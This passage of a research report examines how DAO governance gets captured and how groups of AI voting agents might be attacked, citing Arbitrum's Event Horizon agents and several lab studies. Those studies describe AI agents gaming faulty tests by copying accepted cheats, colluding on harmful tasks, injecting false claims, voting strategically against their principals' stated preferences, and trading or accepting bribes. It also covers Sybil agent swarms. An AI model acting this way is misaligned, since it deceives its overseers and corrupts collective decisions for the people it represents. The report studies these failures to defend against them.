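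That vote is weak evidence about secret ballots themselves. The developers were asking for one Noun and 111 staked ether, which they called an investment in their company, and they had already halved the price after complaints. They also acknowledged doubts about whether secrecy would suit Nouns.

Secret ballots prevent token holders from judging delegates by how they vote. Secrecy also works badly when a few accounts hold most of the votes. If one holder casts 1,000 of the 1,100 votes, the published total reveals that holder's choice, so a vote buyer can pay the holder based on the result.

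### Counting people

Under quadratic voting, 100 tokens carry 10 votes in one account but 100 votes if the holder spreads them over 100 accounts. The rule therefore limits large holders' power only if the DAO can tell when several accounts belong to one person.

Proof of personhood means showing that each account belongs to a different human, for example through passport checks, eye scans or vouching by other members. Some methods do this without revealing the person's name. A DAO can then use quadratic voting or give each person one vote.

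Lloyd and colleagues cite research that found suspicious patterns in 2% to 5% of voting addresses. DAOs usually give one vote per token, so splitting tokens across addresses brings no extra votes. If it did, the share would probably be higher, so an identity check has to withstand much more cheating than DAOs see today.

Even a perfect identity check doesn't stop an attacker from paying real people to vote as instructed. Suppose each person has one vote, 2,000 people usually vote, and others will register and sell their vote for $20. The attacker can outvote the usual voters by hiring 2,001 people for about $40,000, whether the treasury holds $100,000 or $100 million. Buying a majority of tokens, by contrast, usually costs more in a richer DAO. Giving each person one vote weakens large holders, but it could make capture cheaper in a DAO with a large treasury and few voters.

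### Optimism's two chambers

Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, combined two ways of counting votes. Votes in its Token House are weighted by holdings of the OP token. Optimism's *Citizens House* describes a second chamber with one vote per member, intended to reduce the concentration of power and guard against capture of the Token House.

Optimism originally chose citizens it thought would serve those goals. After about three years of trying different models, it adopted public criteria for three groups: end users, applications, and blockchains built with its software. Optimism's *Frequently Asked Questions about Citizenship* explains that a blockchain could qualify by contributing at least 2% of the revenue from all such chains, or by being among the top 15 contributors. The chamber thus came to represent commercial interests as well as individuals, and proof of personhood was at most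 part of the system.

Upgrades put to both chambers passed unless enough members objected. Optimism's voting site lists three proposals that would have failed with 17% opposition but received 0.47%, 1.1% and 3.57%. Members may have approved of the upgrades, or may not have looked at them.

The two houses also had limited power for a raider to capture. In *Petition*, a call for faster decentralisation, getty.gfxlabs.eth complained that neither house could execute code and that both relied on the Optimism Foundation even to create proposals. A raider who won a vote would still have needed the foundation's cooperation, so we can learn little about the Citizens' House from the absence of a takeover.

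In 2026 Optimism paused the Citizens' House. In a reply to Optimism's *Governance Update #12*, a member mentioned declining participation as one of the reasons. Optimism had estimated that citizenship would take only one to three hours a month. Giving members equal votes did not ensure that they used them.

| Safeguard | Failure addressed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Locking tokens to vote | Buying votes and selling the tokens soon afterwards | Moderate: raises the cost of buying, but Curve's vote market grew up around it |
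| Voting tokens that nobody can transfer | Buying votes on an exchange | Limited: DxDAO is the only case here |
| Exit with a share of the treasury | A majority taking the minority's money | Moderate for attentive members: the Nouns exit worked, but attracted traders and did not prevent the later takeover |
| Caps on spending and powers | Large losses from a single vote | Strong in theory, with little record of stopping attacks |
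| Ballots hidden until the close | Late voting and herding | Limited: one of 48 DAOs used them |
| MACI and similar secret ballots | Proof of a sold vote | Good cryptographic arguments, but little use in votes over treasuries |
| Quadratic voting with identity checks | Domination by large holders | Weak against hired voters, and useless if one person can pass as many |
| A second chamber with equal votes | Capture of the token vote | Weak: Optimism's faced no known takeover attempt before its pause |

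## AI agents as voters today

An AI agent that reads proposals and votes on a member's behalf could do most of the work that keeps members from participating. By late 2026, a few DAOs had let such agents vote, but personal agents for every member were still being planned or developed.

### Agents at Arbitrum

The best-documented case is Event Horizon, a service that lets people with few tokens share a large block of votes. They vote among themselves, and the whole block follows the result. In September 2024 Arbitrum's members delegated 7 million ARB from the treasury to Event Horizon for a year. At April 2025 prices, those tokens were worth about $2.4 million.

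Few people used the pool. A critic in the forum thread *Event Horizon Updates* counted an average of 16 voters per proposal, many of whom were already Arbitrum delegates. Event Horizon concluded that people wanted a say but didn't want to do the work, so it gave each user an AI agent. The user tells the agent in a chat what they care about, and the agent reads the discussions, votes and reports back. The user can overrule it at any time. In the same thread, Event Horizon reported more than 120 agents within a couple of weeks.

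Event Horizon argues that 1,000 agents that match their users' wishes 95% of the time represent a community better than 10 people voting for themselves. The 95% figure is illustrative rather than measured, and the argument also depends on whose votes the agents get wrong. Suppose 525 of the 1,000 users oppose a proposal and 475 support it. If the 50 wrong votes are spread evenly across all 1,000 agents, the proposal still fails, by about 523 to 477. If all 50 come from agents whose users oppose it, the proposal passes by 525 to 475. Agents that run on the same model could easily make the same mistake.

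Someone also used several accounts, known as Sybil identities, to sway a vote in the pool in which only about 30 accounts took part. Event Horizon responded by routing every vote through agents that it could freeze. It also began tracking network addresses and comparing users' chats for signs that one person controlled several agents. A committee of keyholders got 22 hours after each vote to veto the pool's decision. Event Horizon admitted that this made the pool more centralised, but thought that was acceptable because users had not paid for their votes.

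It also claimed that every new agent made the pool harder to capture. That is true only if the agents belong to different people. In a later forum thread, SEEDGov, a group of Arbitrum delegates, pointed out that Event Horizon had 187 active agents, although barely 18 people had voted the previous December, and asked who controlled the agents.

In May 2025 L2BEAT, a research group and Arbitrum delegate, objected in *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* that members had approved a scheme to involve more people, but had never approved the switch to AI. It offered members three options: leave the 7 million ARB in place, cut it to 100,000, or end the scheme. Event Horizon supported holding the vote, and its own pool backed the cut with 189 of 218 votes. The cut won, and according to an update to the proposal, the keyholders had begun returning 6.9 million ARB to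 the treasury.

Some delegates had wanted to keep the block because it always voted and Arbitrum was struggling to meet its quorum. Reliable votes help honest proposals pass, but they protect a DAO only if the agents can recognise bad ones. One participant complained that nobody could see how the agents reached decisions or where to find their voting record, but thought Event Horizon had done no harm.

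The pool has kept voting with its smaller block, and was still voting on Arbitrum proposals in 2026. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025) records 385 votes in the pool's ballot on the gaming fund's council election, but not how many people were behind them.

Arbitrum's decision limited one service, not AI voting in general. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, found no DAO that caps the share of votes AI agents may hold. It warns that one capable agent could gather delegations from many users and become the kind of dominant delegate that DAOs already have.

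### Polkadot, NEAR and panels of models

Polkadot, a network of linked blockchains, has also tried an AI delegate. In 2025, Karim applied to the network's delegate programme to run a voting system called MAGI-V0 as a "social experiment" (*Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*), and the programme accepted the application. The system, now called Cybergov, puts each proposal to three language models. All three abstained on *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot's Treasury*. The system's technical write-up, *Cybergov V0*, argues that today's AI can help with governance but shouldn't govern alone. The programme also received an application for a second AI system, GoverNoun (*Decentralized Voices Cohort 5 Application*), but it is unclear whether it was accepted.

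The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, has a more ambitious plan for "digital twins" that learn members' preferences and vote for them. It intends to start with something like a chatbot, then build agents that represent large groups, and finally give each member their own agent. Cointelegraph reported that the system was still in development, and no launch has been reported since. *H-AI-L to the Chief* (Rettig, 2025), a talk by a NEAR researcher, described a plan for an "AI President" to govern NEAR so that people could focus on other things.

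Panels of agents can also settle questions of fact. Xia and colleagues describe a draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8033, under which each agent on a council puts down a deposit and submits a sealed answer before any answers are revealed. Sealing the answers stops agents from copying one another.

Outside blockchains, developers can have several models vote on an answer or on whether to approve an action, and researchers have built such groups to study attacks on them. But there is little public evidence that organisations rely on these votes, and no public record of them comparable to the one DAOs leave on a blockchain.

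### Buterin's personal agents

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin proposed giving each DAO member a personal AI agent. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* reports that he considers lack of attention the main weakness of DAOs. The agent would learn from the member's writing, conversations and stated views. According to AMBCrypto, it would handle routine votes and alert the member when something important came up. If it didn't know what the member would want, it would explain the issue and ask.

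Buterin also wants agents to help people share what they know before a vote. Averaging the opinions of people who each know only some of the relevant facts can give a poor answer. Agents could collect information from many members and point out where those members agree, without revealing private details.

*Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes the several privacy tools the proposal relies on as protection against coercion and bribery. With a zero-knowledge proof, a member could show they are entitled to vote without revealing their account or choice, so someone who bribed them could not easily check how they voted. For confidential matters such as pay disputes, an agent could examine the evidence inside a secure chip and release only its judgement. Another option is multi-party computation, in which several computers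 compute a result together without any of them seeing all the data.

Like MACI, these tools do less to stop a member who willingly hands over control, in this case by letting a buyer instruct the agent.

A more basic difficulty is deciding which votes are important enough to ask the user about. The Tornado Cash proposal of 2023 looked like a repeat of an earlier upgrade, so a personal agent might have treated it as routine and approved it without asking. Asking the user protects against such proposals only if the agent can recognise that they are dangerous.

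Buterin opposes handing power to AI itself. He called "AI becomes the government" dystopian, saying it produces "slop" while AI is weak and is "doom-maximizing once AI becomes strong". He had earlier warned that if an AI allocated funds, people would fill their applications with text designed to manipulate it. ForkLog's *Who Governs the Bots?* describes his alternative, in which anyone can contribute a model and a human jury checks the results.

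Some critics object even to agents that only represent people. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a reply on the Ethereum Research forum, argues that people should vote directly and in secret, with AI allowed only to read. The reply promotes its writers' own untested voting system, but the objection is reasonable because an agent has to guess what its principal values, while a person who votes can express it directly. However, direct voting requires attention that members have been unwilling to give.

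The Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Supercooperation'* reports a poll of 57 people at a workshop on AI and democracy. Of 33 statements, they agreed most strongly that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they meet real political incentives. The statement they rejected most was that by 2036 people would be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want.

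Research on delegation between people is another reason for caution. In two experiments that Xia and colleagues cite, participants delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the groups made worse decisions than they would have if everyone had voted. People might delegate even more readily to an agent that requires no effort from them, though the experiments did not test this.

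### What agreement with past votes proves

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Arbitrum. For each proposal, the software collected the text, the forum discussion, similar past proposals and data on how the vote was going. It then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small, now outdated OpenAI model, to choose the option that would most help the organisation grow in the long run. The model's choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with an average of 76.6% for people who had voted at least five times.

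The model had access to the votes already cast, but this made little difference. Agreement was still 91.7% when the model had only information from before the vote.

A more serious problem is that most proposals pass, so a voter who always says yes would also score well. The paper doesn't give that voter's score, but its breakdown of the results allows an estimate. It labels 2,913 of 3,382 proposals "change = yes". If this means that members adopted a change, a voter who always supported change would have matched the result about

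2,913 / 3,382 ≈ 86%

of the time. The share is almost the same for votes with only two options. However, a note in the paper defines the label by what the proposal called for, not by what members decided. If the note is right, the breakdown doesn't reveal how many proposals passed.

If the 86% figure is correct, someone who approved everything without reading it would beat the average human voter by more than nine points, so the model's lead over people is weak evidence of good judgement. The model did beat such a voter by about six points, and it matched 64% of the two-option decisions against change, so it wasn't approving everything. But some of the old results may have been in its training data, which would have made them easier to predict.

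Close votes are a harder test. The model matched the result in only 54% of the 156 votes where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting weight. It matched 58% of the 118 close votes with two options, which is not clearly better than chance. In the close votes, the model agreed on average with 67% of voters but only 45% of the voting weight, so it was closer to the majority of voters than to the large holders who often decided the result.

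The study also compared how token prices moved after votes. In two-option votes for change, the price rose after 45.9% of the decisions the model supported and 45.7% of the decisions the DAOs made. The comparison can't show whether the model chose better or worse than members, because the two sets of decisions were almost identical.

Agreement is an especially poor test of whether an agent can resist capture. Only about 0.7% of the proposals in the study by Cai's team were malicious. If members had rejected all of those, an agent that approved them all but otherwise voted as members did would still agree with members on about 99.3% of proposals. When an attack succeeds, as at BonkDAO, an agent that matches the result has voted with the attacker.

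*QOC DAO* sets out a path from human voting to AI recommendations and finally to agents that decide alone. It cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which AI recommendations matched 97% of past decisions. That figure is weak evidence of the AI's judgement unless many of the decisions were close or went against the proposer.

### When an agent might misreport its preferences

Voters can sometimes gain by voting against the option they prefer when there are three or more options, but never in a yes-or-no majority vote. Suppose an agent's principal prefers A to B and B to C. Two of the other four voters choose B and two choose C, and C wins any tie. If the agent votes honestly for A, C wins. If it votes for B, B wins, which its principal prefers to C. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every voting rule with at least three possible winners sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot, unless the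 rule uses chance or lets one voter dictate the result. Arbitrum's three-way vote on Event Horizon could have created such an opportunity, and council elections can too.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models find ballots that give them a better result than an honest vote. The test uses 600 small elections with five voters and three to five options. The model receives its assigned preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties. A program tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120, and identifies the ones that give the best result. In half of the elections, no ballot does better than an honest one. Different versions of the instructions tell the model to vote sincerely, to get the best result it can, to remember that honest voting matters, or to act as an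 expert on voting.

The paper reports no results from language models, so it doesn't yet show how often they find a profitable dishonest ballot, which rules they manipulate most easily, or how often they try when there is nothing to gain. It does report that, in elections where an improvement is possible, a random ballot would improve the result 22% of the time on average, though the rate varies by rule.

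| Voting rule | How it picks the winner | Random ballots that beat an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | Eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, then recounts | 29.9% |
| Plurality | Counts first choices only | 26.9% |
| Copeland | Compares the options in pairs | 21.7% |
| Approval | Counts how many voters approve of each option | 18.7% |
| Borda | Gives points for each place in a ranking | 12.8% |

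These percentages don't show which rules would be easiest for a language model to manipulate. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite work by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate votes with limited information. Borda was relatively easy for those networks to manipulate and instant runoff was relatively hard, the reverse of the order for random ballots.

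The benchmark's measure of pointless manipulation is also flawed because it counts any ballot that differs from the honest one, even if the difference can't affect the result. Under plurality, a model that put its true favourite first but swapped its fourth and fifth choices would count as attempting manipulation. Partly for this reason, random ballots score 92.8% on this measure.

Unlike voters in most elections, the models in this test can see everyone else's ballot. But many DAOs show votes as they come in, so an agent that waited until the last few minutes to vote would have almost as much information.

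## Experiments on capturing groups of AI agents

Most of the evidence on capturing groups of AI agents comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers give several agents a shared task, then make one of them hostile or show the others a bad example. Few of these experiments include a formal vote. The tasks are short, and nobody loses real money if the group fails. Because the researchers often create the hostile agent themselves, the results show how well a group withstands one, but not how often one would appear.

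### One hostile member

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, tested whether one insider could stop a group from agreeing. Four agents, all using OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, started at random positions on a line numbered 0 to 20. They had ten rounds to exchange messages and move, and the group succeeded if its three honest members reached the same number. The fourth was an ordinary agent, an agent with hidden instructions to prevent agreement, or an attacker that had learned through practice to delay agreement.

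The honest agents agreed in 95% of games without an attacker, 86% with the instructed attacker and 83% with the trained one. Each figure comes from 500 games, so the attackers clearly reduced agreement, but the difference between the two attackers could be due to chance.

The honest agents' temperaments, which the researchers set by instruction, seemed to matter too. Among three suggestible agents, the instructed attacker cut agreement from 96% to 72%. Among two stubborn agents and a neutral one, agreement was higher with that attacker (92%) than without it (82%). The researchers ran only 50 games of each kind, so some of this variation is probably noise.

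When every honest member must agree, an insider can easily block a decision because it only needs to keep one of them from agreeing. The experiment measured whether the attacker could block a decision, not whether it could choose one, so it resembles the abstentions that blocked proposals at Nouns more than the raid on BonkDAO.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests teams of four agents that do different jobs in fields such as law, finance and health care. In the collusion tests, some agents had instructions to work together on a specific harmful action. Across ten models and three ways of organising the team, the colluders fully succeeded in 0% to 34% of cases, and usually in fewer than 10%. The paper's text gives a narrower range, 2% to 16%.

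The teams almost never refused the harmful task, so these low rates aren't evidence that they resisted. Most attempts failed because the agents tried the task but didn't finish it. The score also fell when one colluder did its part but another did not. The models included GPT-4 and several small open ones. Newer models might refuse more often or be better at finishing the task.

The success of collusion also depended on how a team organised its work. Averaged over the ten models, collusion succeeded in 13% of cases when agents took turns in a fixed order, 4% when a lead agent assigned the work, and 3% when each agent chose who went next. A lead agent can keep a team on track, but Kavathekar and colleagues warn that it is also a single point of failure. Disruption succeeded much more often than collusion. One agent that produced wrong or nonsensical output achieved its aim in 44% to 47% of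 cases on average, depending on the team's structure.

Agents can sometimes recognise an adversary. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiated repeatedly and voted on one another's proposals. They accepted the adversary's proposals in 15% to 28% of their votes, compared with 48% to 60% for honest proposals. They could judge a proposer by its past dealings, which DAO members could not do with a stranger's first proposal. However, with one model and one way of assessing trust, most of the distrust fell on honest agents that bargained hard.

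### False claims and the agents that check them

A hostile agent may not need to persuade everyone if other agents repeat its claims. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) studied this in groups of six agents, two each running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The groups answered 1,317 factual questions. Over five rounds, each agent read its neighbours' answers and wrote a new one, and the group then adopted the answer with the most support. This is a kind of vote, although the defended groups gave less weight to agents that had made false claims.

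Jamshidi tried three attacks. In the first, one compromised agent introduced false claims at the start. In the second, two compromised agents supported the same false claims. The third corrupted the checker that judged whether claims were true. It did the most harm, leaving the undefended group with 75% accuracy. The single agent did more damage than the pair, but its attack used about a quarter more false claims, so this was not a fair test of collusion. The paper's tables are also inconsistent with each other in places, so the rankings are more reliable than the exact percentages.

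In undefended groups, more discussion raised the share of false claims from 8.2% when agents answered in one round to 16.1% when they had ten. The share was also higher in larger groups, at 15.7% with twelve agents and 9.4% with three. It was 9.1% when agents sat in a ring and heard only their neighbours, but 13.9% when a few well-connected agents passed on most of the messages.

Mixing models did not visibly protect the group. The mixed group's rate was 11.8%, while the three groups that each used a single model averaged 11.3%. Six copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most reliable of the three models, had a lower rate than the mixed group, at 8.8%.

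Jamshidi then tested three defences, separately and together:

| Defence | False claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 81.2% |
| Shutting out unreliable agents | 10.4% | 82.9% |
| Giving unreliable agents less weight | 9.7% | 83.6% |
| Checking claims against outside evidence | 8.9% | 84.4% |
| All three | 7.2% | 86.7% |

Outside checking helped most, but all three defences depend on an accurate checker, because its verdicts also determine which agents count as unreliable. When Jamshidi randomly altered 30% of those verdicts, the share of false claims rose to 11.9%, about the same as with no defence. The strictest setting for shutting out agents removed almost two of the six on average. It reduced the share of false claims to 6.1%, but accuracy was only 84.1%, perhaps because the group had also lost useful members.

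### Cheating that spreads by example

Most agents in a much larger study had no instructions to misbehave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The experiments used six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests, so a successful cheat looked like approved work.

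Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The gap may overstate the effect of the example, because some problems are easier to cheat on, and agents working on those were more likely to have a cheating teammate. Vaid avoided this difficulty in another experiment by controlling what the record contained. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose the least, from 17% to 58%.

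The 44% starting point for GPT-5.6 Luna is high because the rules alone can lead agents to cheat. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do so. Among agents in teams with an empty record who weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the developer's name is a poor predictor of how a group will behave.

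Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents may have taken acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass the test. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

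Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A similar note in the record of submissions, instead of the chat, had almost no effect.

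Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, other planted agents were honest, and none of the work was labelled. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest planted agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

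Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In a separate test, agents saw either an accepted cheat or an empty record before getting a new problem. When they continued in the same conversation, those that had seen the cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen the empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation may therefore limit the spread of cheating.

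Vaid's agents were not voting, but a DAO's record of passed proposals could influence AI voters in a similar way. An agent that sees members approve a vague request for money might treat the next one as normal. The study did not test this.

Outside the laboratory, *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents overwhelmed the moderation of a small German wiki with 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months, though this did not involve a vote.

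### Agents that make the same mistakes

Agents can also make the same mistakes without communicating, because many of them have learned from similar text in similar ways. A hundred votes from such agents contain much less information than a hundred independent opinions.

The loss depends on the correlation between the agents' errors, r. It is 0 if one agent's mistake gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always err together. If each vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger:

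v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The number of effective independent voters is the number of unrelated votes whose average would be equally precise. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives it by setting the expression above equal to v divided by that number, which gives

effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 100 agents with a correlation of 0.5, this is

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 100 / 50.5 ≈ 2.

A thousand such agents would still count as about 2, because the result can never exceed 1/r.

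Measured correlations are often this high. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software, and *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined AI trading signals. Applying the formula to their figures gives:

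| Source | Votes combined | Correlation | Effective voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The figure for software classification measures agreement between the models' answers, including correct ones, so it probably overstates how often they err together. People make correlated mistakes too, but less often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli found that human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 effective voters on three sets of questions, while the nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5.

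In the first of Kohli's three sets, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, but that answer was right only 90.9% of the time. Nine independent voters of similar ability would have been right about 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if it agreed with most of 100 people, and many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings. Cleverer ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation between the models' answers.

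Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

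*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. When models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

Choosing models from different developers gives limited protection against shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading their judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' judgements, that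 share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The reason is that shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, both accept it with probability

p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two voters are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong together 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each voter's error rate to 10% reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate model can therefore be a better second voter than one whose errors are less correlated with the first voter's.

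The number of effective voters doesn't fully determine how often a majority is right. Suppose 100 agents are each right 70% of the time. Half the time they all copy one answer, and otherwise they judge independently. The correlation is 0.5, so they count as two voters, but their majority is right about 85% of the time:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100% = 85%.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* uses a similar case to show that the ceiling on effective voters doesn't limit every benefit of a larger group. In this example, however, adding agents can't remove the 15% of cases in which everyone copies a wrong answer.

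An attacker would look for those cases. If one misleading proposal fools most of the agents, the attacker gains their votes without buying any, and adding more agents of the same kind doesn't make the attack harder. Under voting-bloc entropy, agents that always reach the same verdict would count as one bloc, however many people own them. However, the correlations above come from ordinary questions, and they could be higher or lower for text written to deceive.

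### Bribes and extra identities

Few studies directly test vote buying among AI agents. The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues tests how a single model votes, but not whether someone can pay it to change its vote. The closest study is *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026). In it, groups of five agents decided how much to contribute to a shared fund, and every five rounds they held a plurality vote to elect a manager who could reward or punish members.

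Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered voters private favours when the job was unpaid, but five of the six models, all but GPT-4o, did so when it came with a salary. Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 offers per 100 turns, and Grok's rose from 0 to 1.4. The agents had instructions to maximise their own earnings, and the rules stated that candidates could send private deal messages. The experiment therefore shows that models will trade favours when the rules allow it, but it does not show whether they would break a rule to do so.

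Both sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace. Voters broke 39%, and managers broke 33%. This is limited reassurance, because the agents had no way to enforce a bargain, whereas a program on a blockchain can check a vote and release the payment automatically.

It is also unclear whether the deals changed any result. Groups running on a single model kept their first manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to challengers splitting the opposing vote. They ran each version of the game only five times, so small differences between models are unreliable.

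A second experiment tested bribing someone who enforces the rules, which is more like bribing a guardian than a voter. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) ran 4,320 games in which five agents could contribute to a common pool and a leader could fine those who did not. Members could also offer the leader money. Among members who contributed nothing, GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined those who offered no money an average of 7.7 points and those who offered money 1.8. When leaders were told to put the group's earnings first, the fines were 2.3 and 0.7, so those who offered money still got a large discount. Members running on Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered money, and leaders running on that model gave no comparable discount.

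Publishing the offers and fines did not solve the problem. Baltaji and Varshney added a member that never contributed but offered the leader one point a round. This reduced total earnings in the GPT-5.6 Luna groups by 15% to 19% when the dealings were private and by 20% to 26% when they were public. The other members also cut their contributions more sharply when the dealings were public, perhaps because they saw the free rider escape punishment. They could not replace the leader, whereas Arbitrum's delegates could still vote against blockful when it disclosed that it had bought votes.

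Sybil identities are harder to assess from these studies, because none let an attacker add members to a group. Jamshidi's paired attack comes closest, since one adversary controlled two of the six agents, but the group's size was fixed. In an open vote, an attacker might be able to keep adding agents until they outnumbered the honest ones.

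## Which failures carry over to AI agents

Each kind of DAO capture depended on particular conditions, and it is reasonable to expect the same failure in a group of AI agents that meets those conditions, although the DAO record can't show this directly. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) draws the parallel most directly. Where several agents must approve an action, Algithami sees the main danger as capture of the quorum rather than a fault in any one agent. Fake agents, bribes or a cartel could all produce an approval that looks correct. Algithami is classifying threats here, and had few incidents involving agents to check the classification against.

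There are also few groups of AI agents with collective governance to capture so far. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) notes that systems of AI agents rarely use explicit rules to combine the agents' choices. Most predictions about capture therefore concern groups that don't exist yet.

### One owner or several

Which failures carry over depends a lot on who owns the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations follow agreed rules, or agents interact in an open environment with no common authority.

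The kind of capture that DAOs have suffered is mainly a risk for agents that have different principals. Suppose the five clinics that buy supplies together all belonged to one company. A supplier that misled three of their agents would win that week's order, but once the company noticed, it could replace the agents or abolish the vote without asking anyone. Most DAOs have no such owner, so an attacker with a majority can keep control.

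### Borrowed weight

Borrowing votes worked in DAOs because voting weight depended on something a person could hold briefly and then return. In a group of agents, weight might depend on the number of accounts or the amount of work each agent does. Anyone can open accounts and rent computing power, so an open group would have the same weakness.

Buying a majority might be even easier among AI agents. A DAO has a limited number of tokens, and an attacker can borrow only what lenders offer, but there is no fixed supply of agents. Suppose an open group has 500 honest agents with one vote each, and it costs $2 to create another agent and run it for a day. An attacker could outnumber the honest agents for about $1,000, whether the group controls $10,000 or $10 million.

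Large groups of agents with few people behind them already exist. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals, or roughly one for every 88 agents. The researchers may have missed some principals, and the figure doesn't show that anyone used the agents to sway a decision.

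In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes a voting system for agents that jointly maintain a store of knowledge. New agents get very little weight until they have built up a good record. If a newcomer's vote counted as 0.05 of a full vote in the example, the attacker would need just over 10,000 new agents instead of 501, at a cost of about $20,000. That would be a real obstacle to attacking a small group, but not to attacking one with millions of dollars to protect. Johnson acknowledges that someone could create thousands of agents, and that agents with larger computing budgets can earn more influence by taking part more often.

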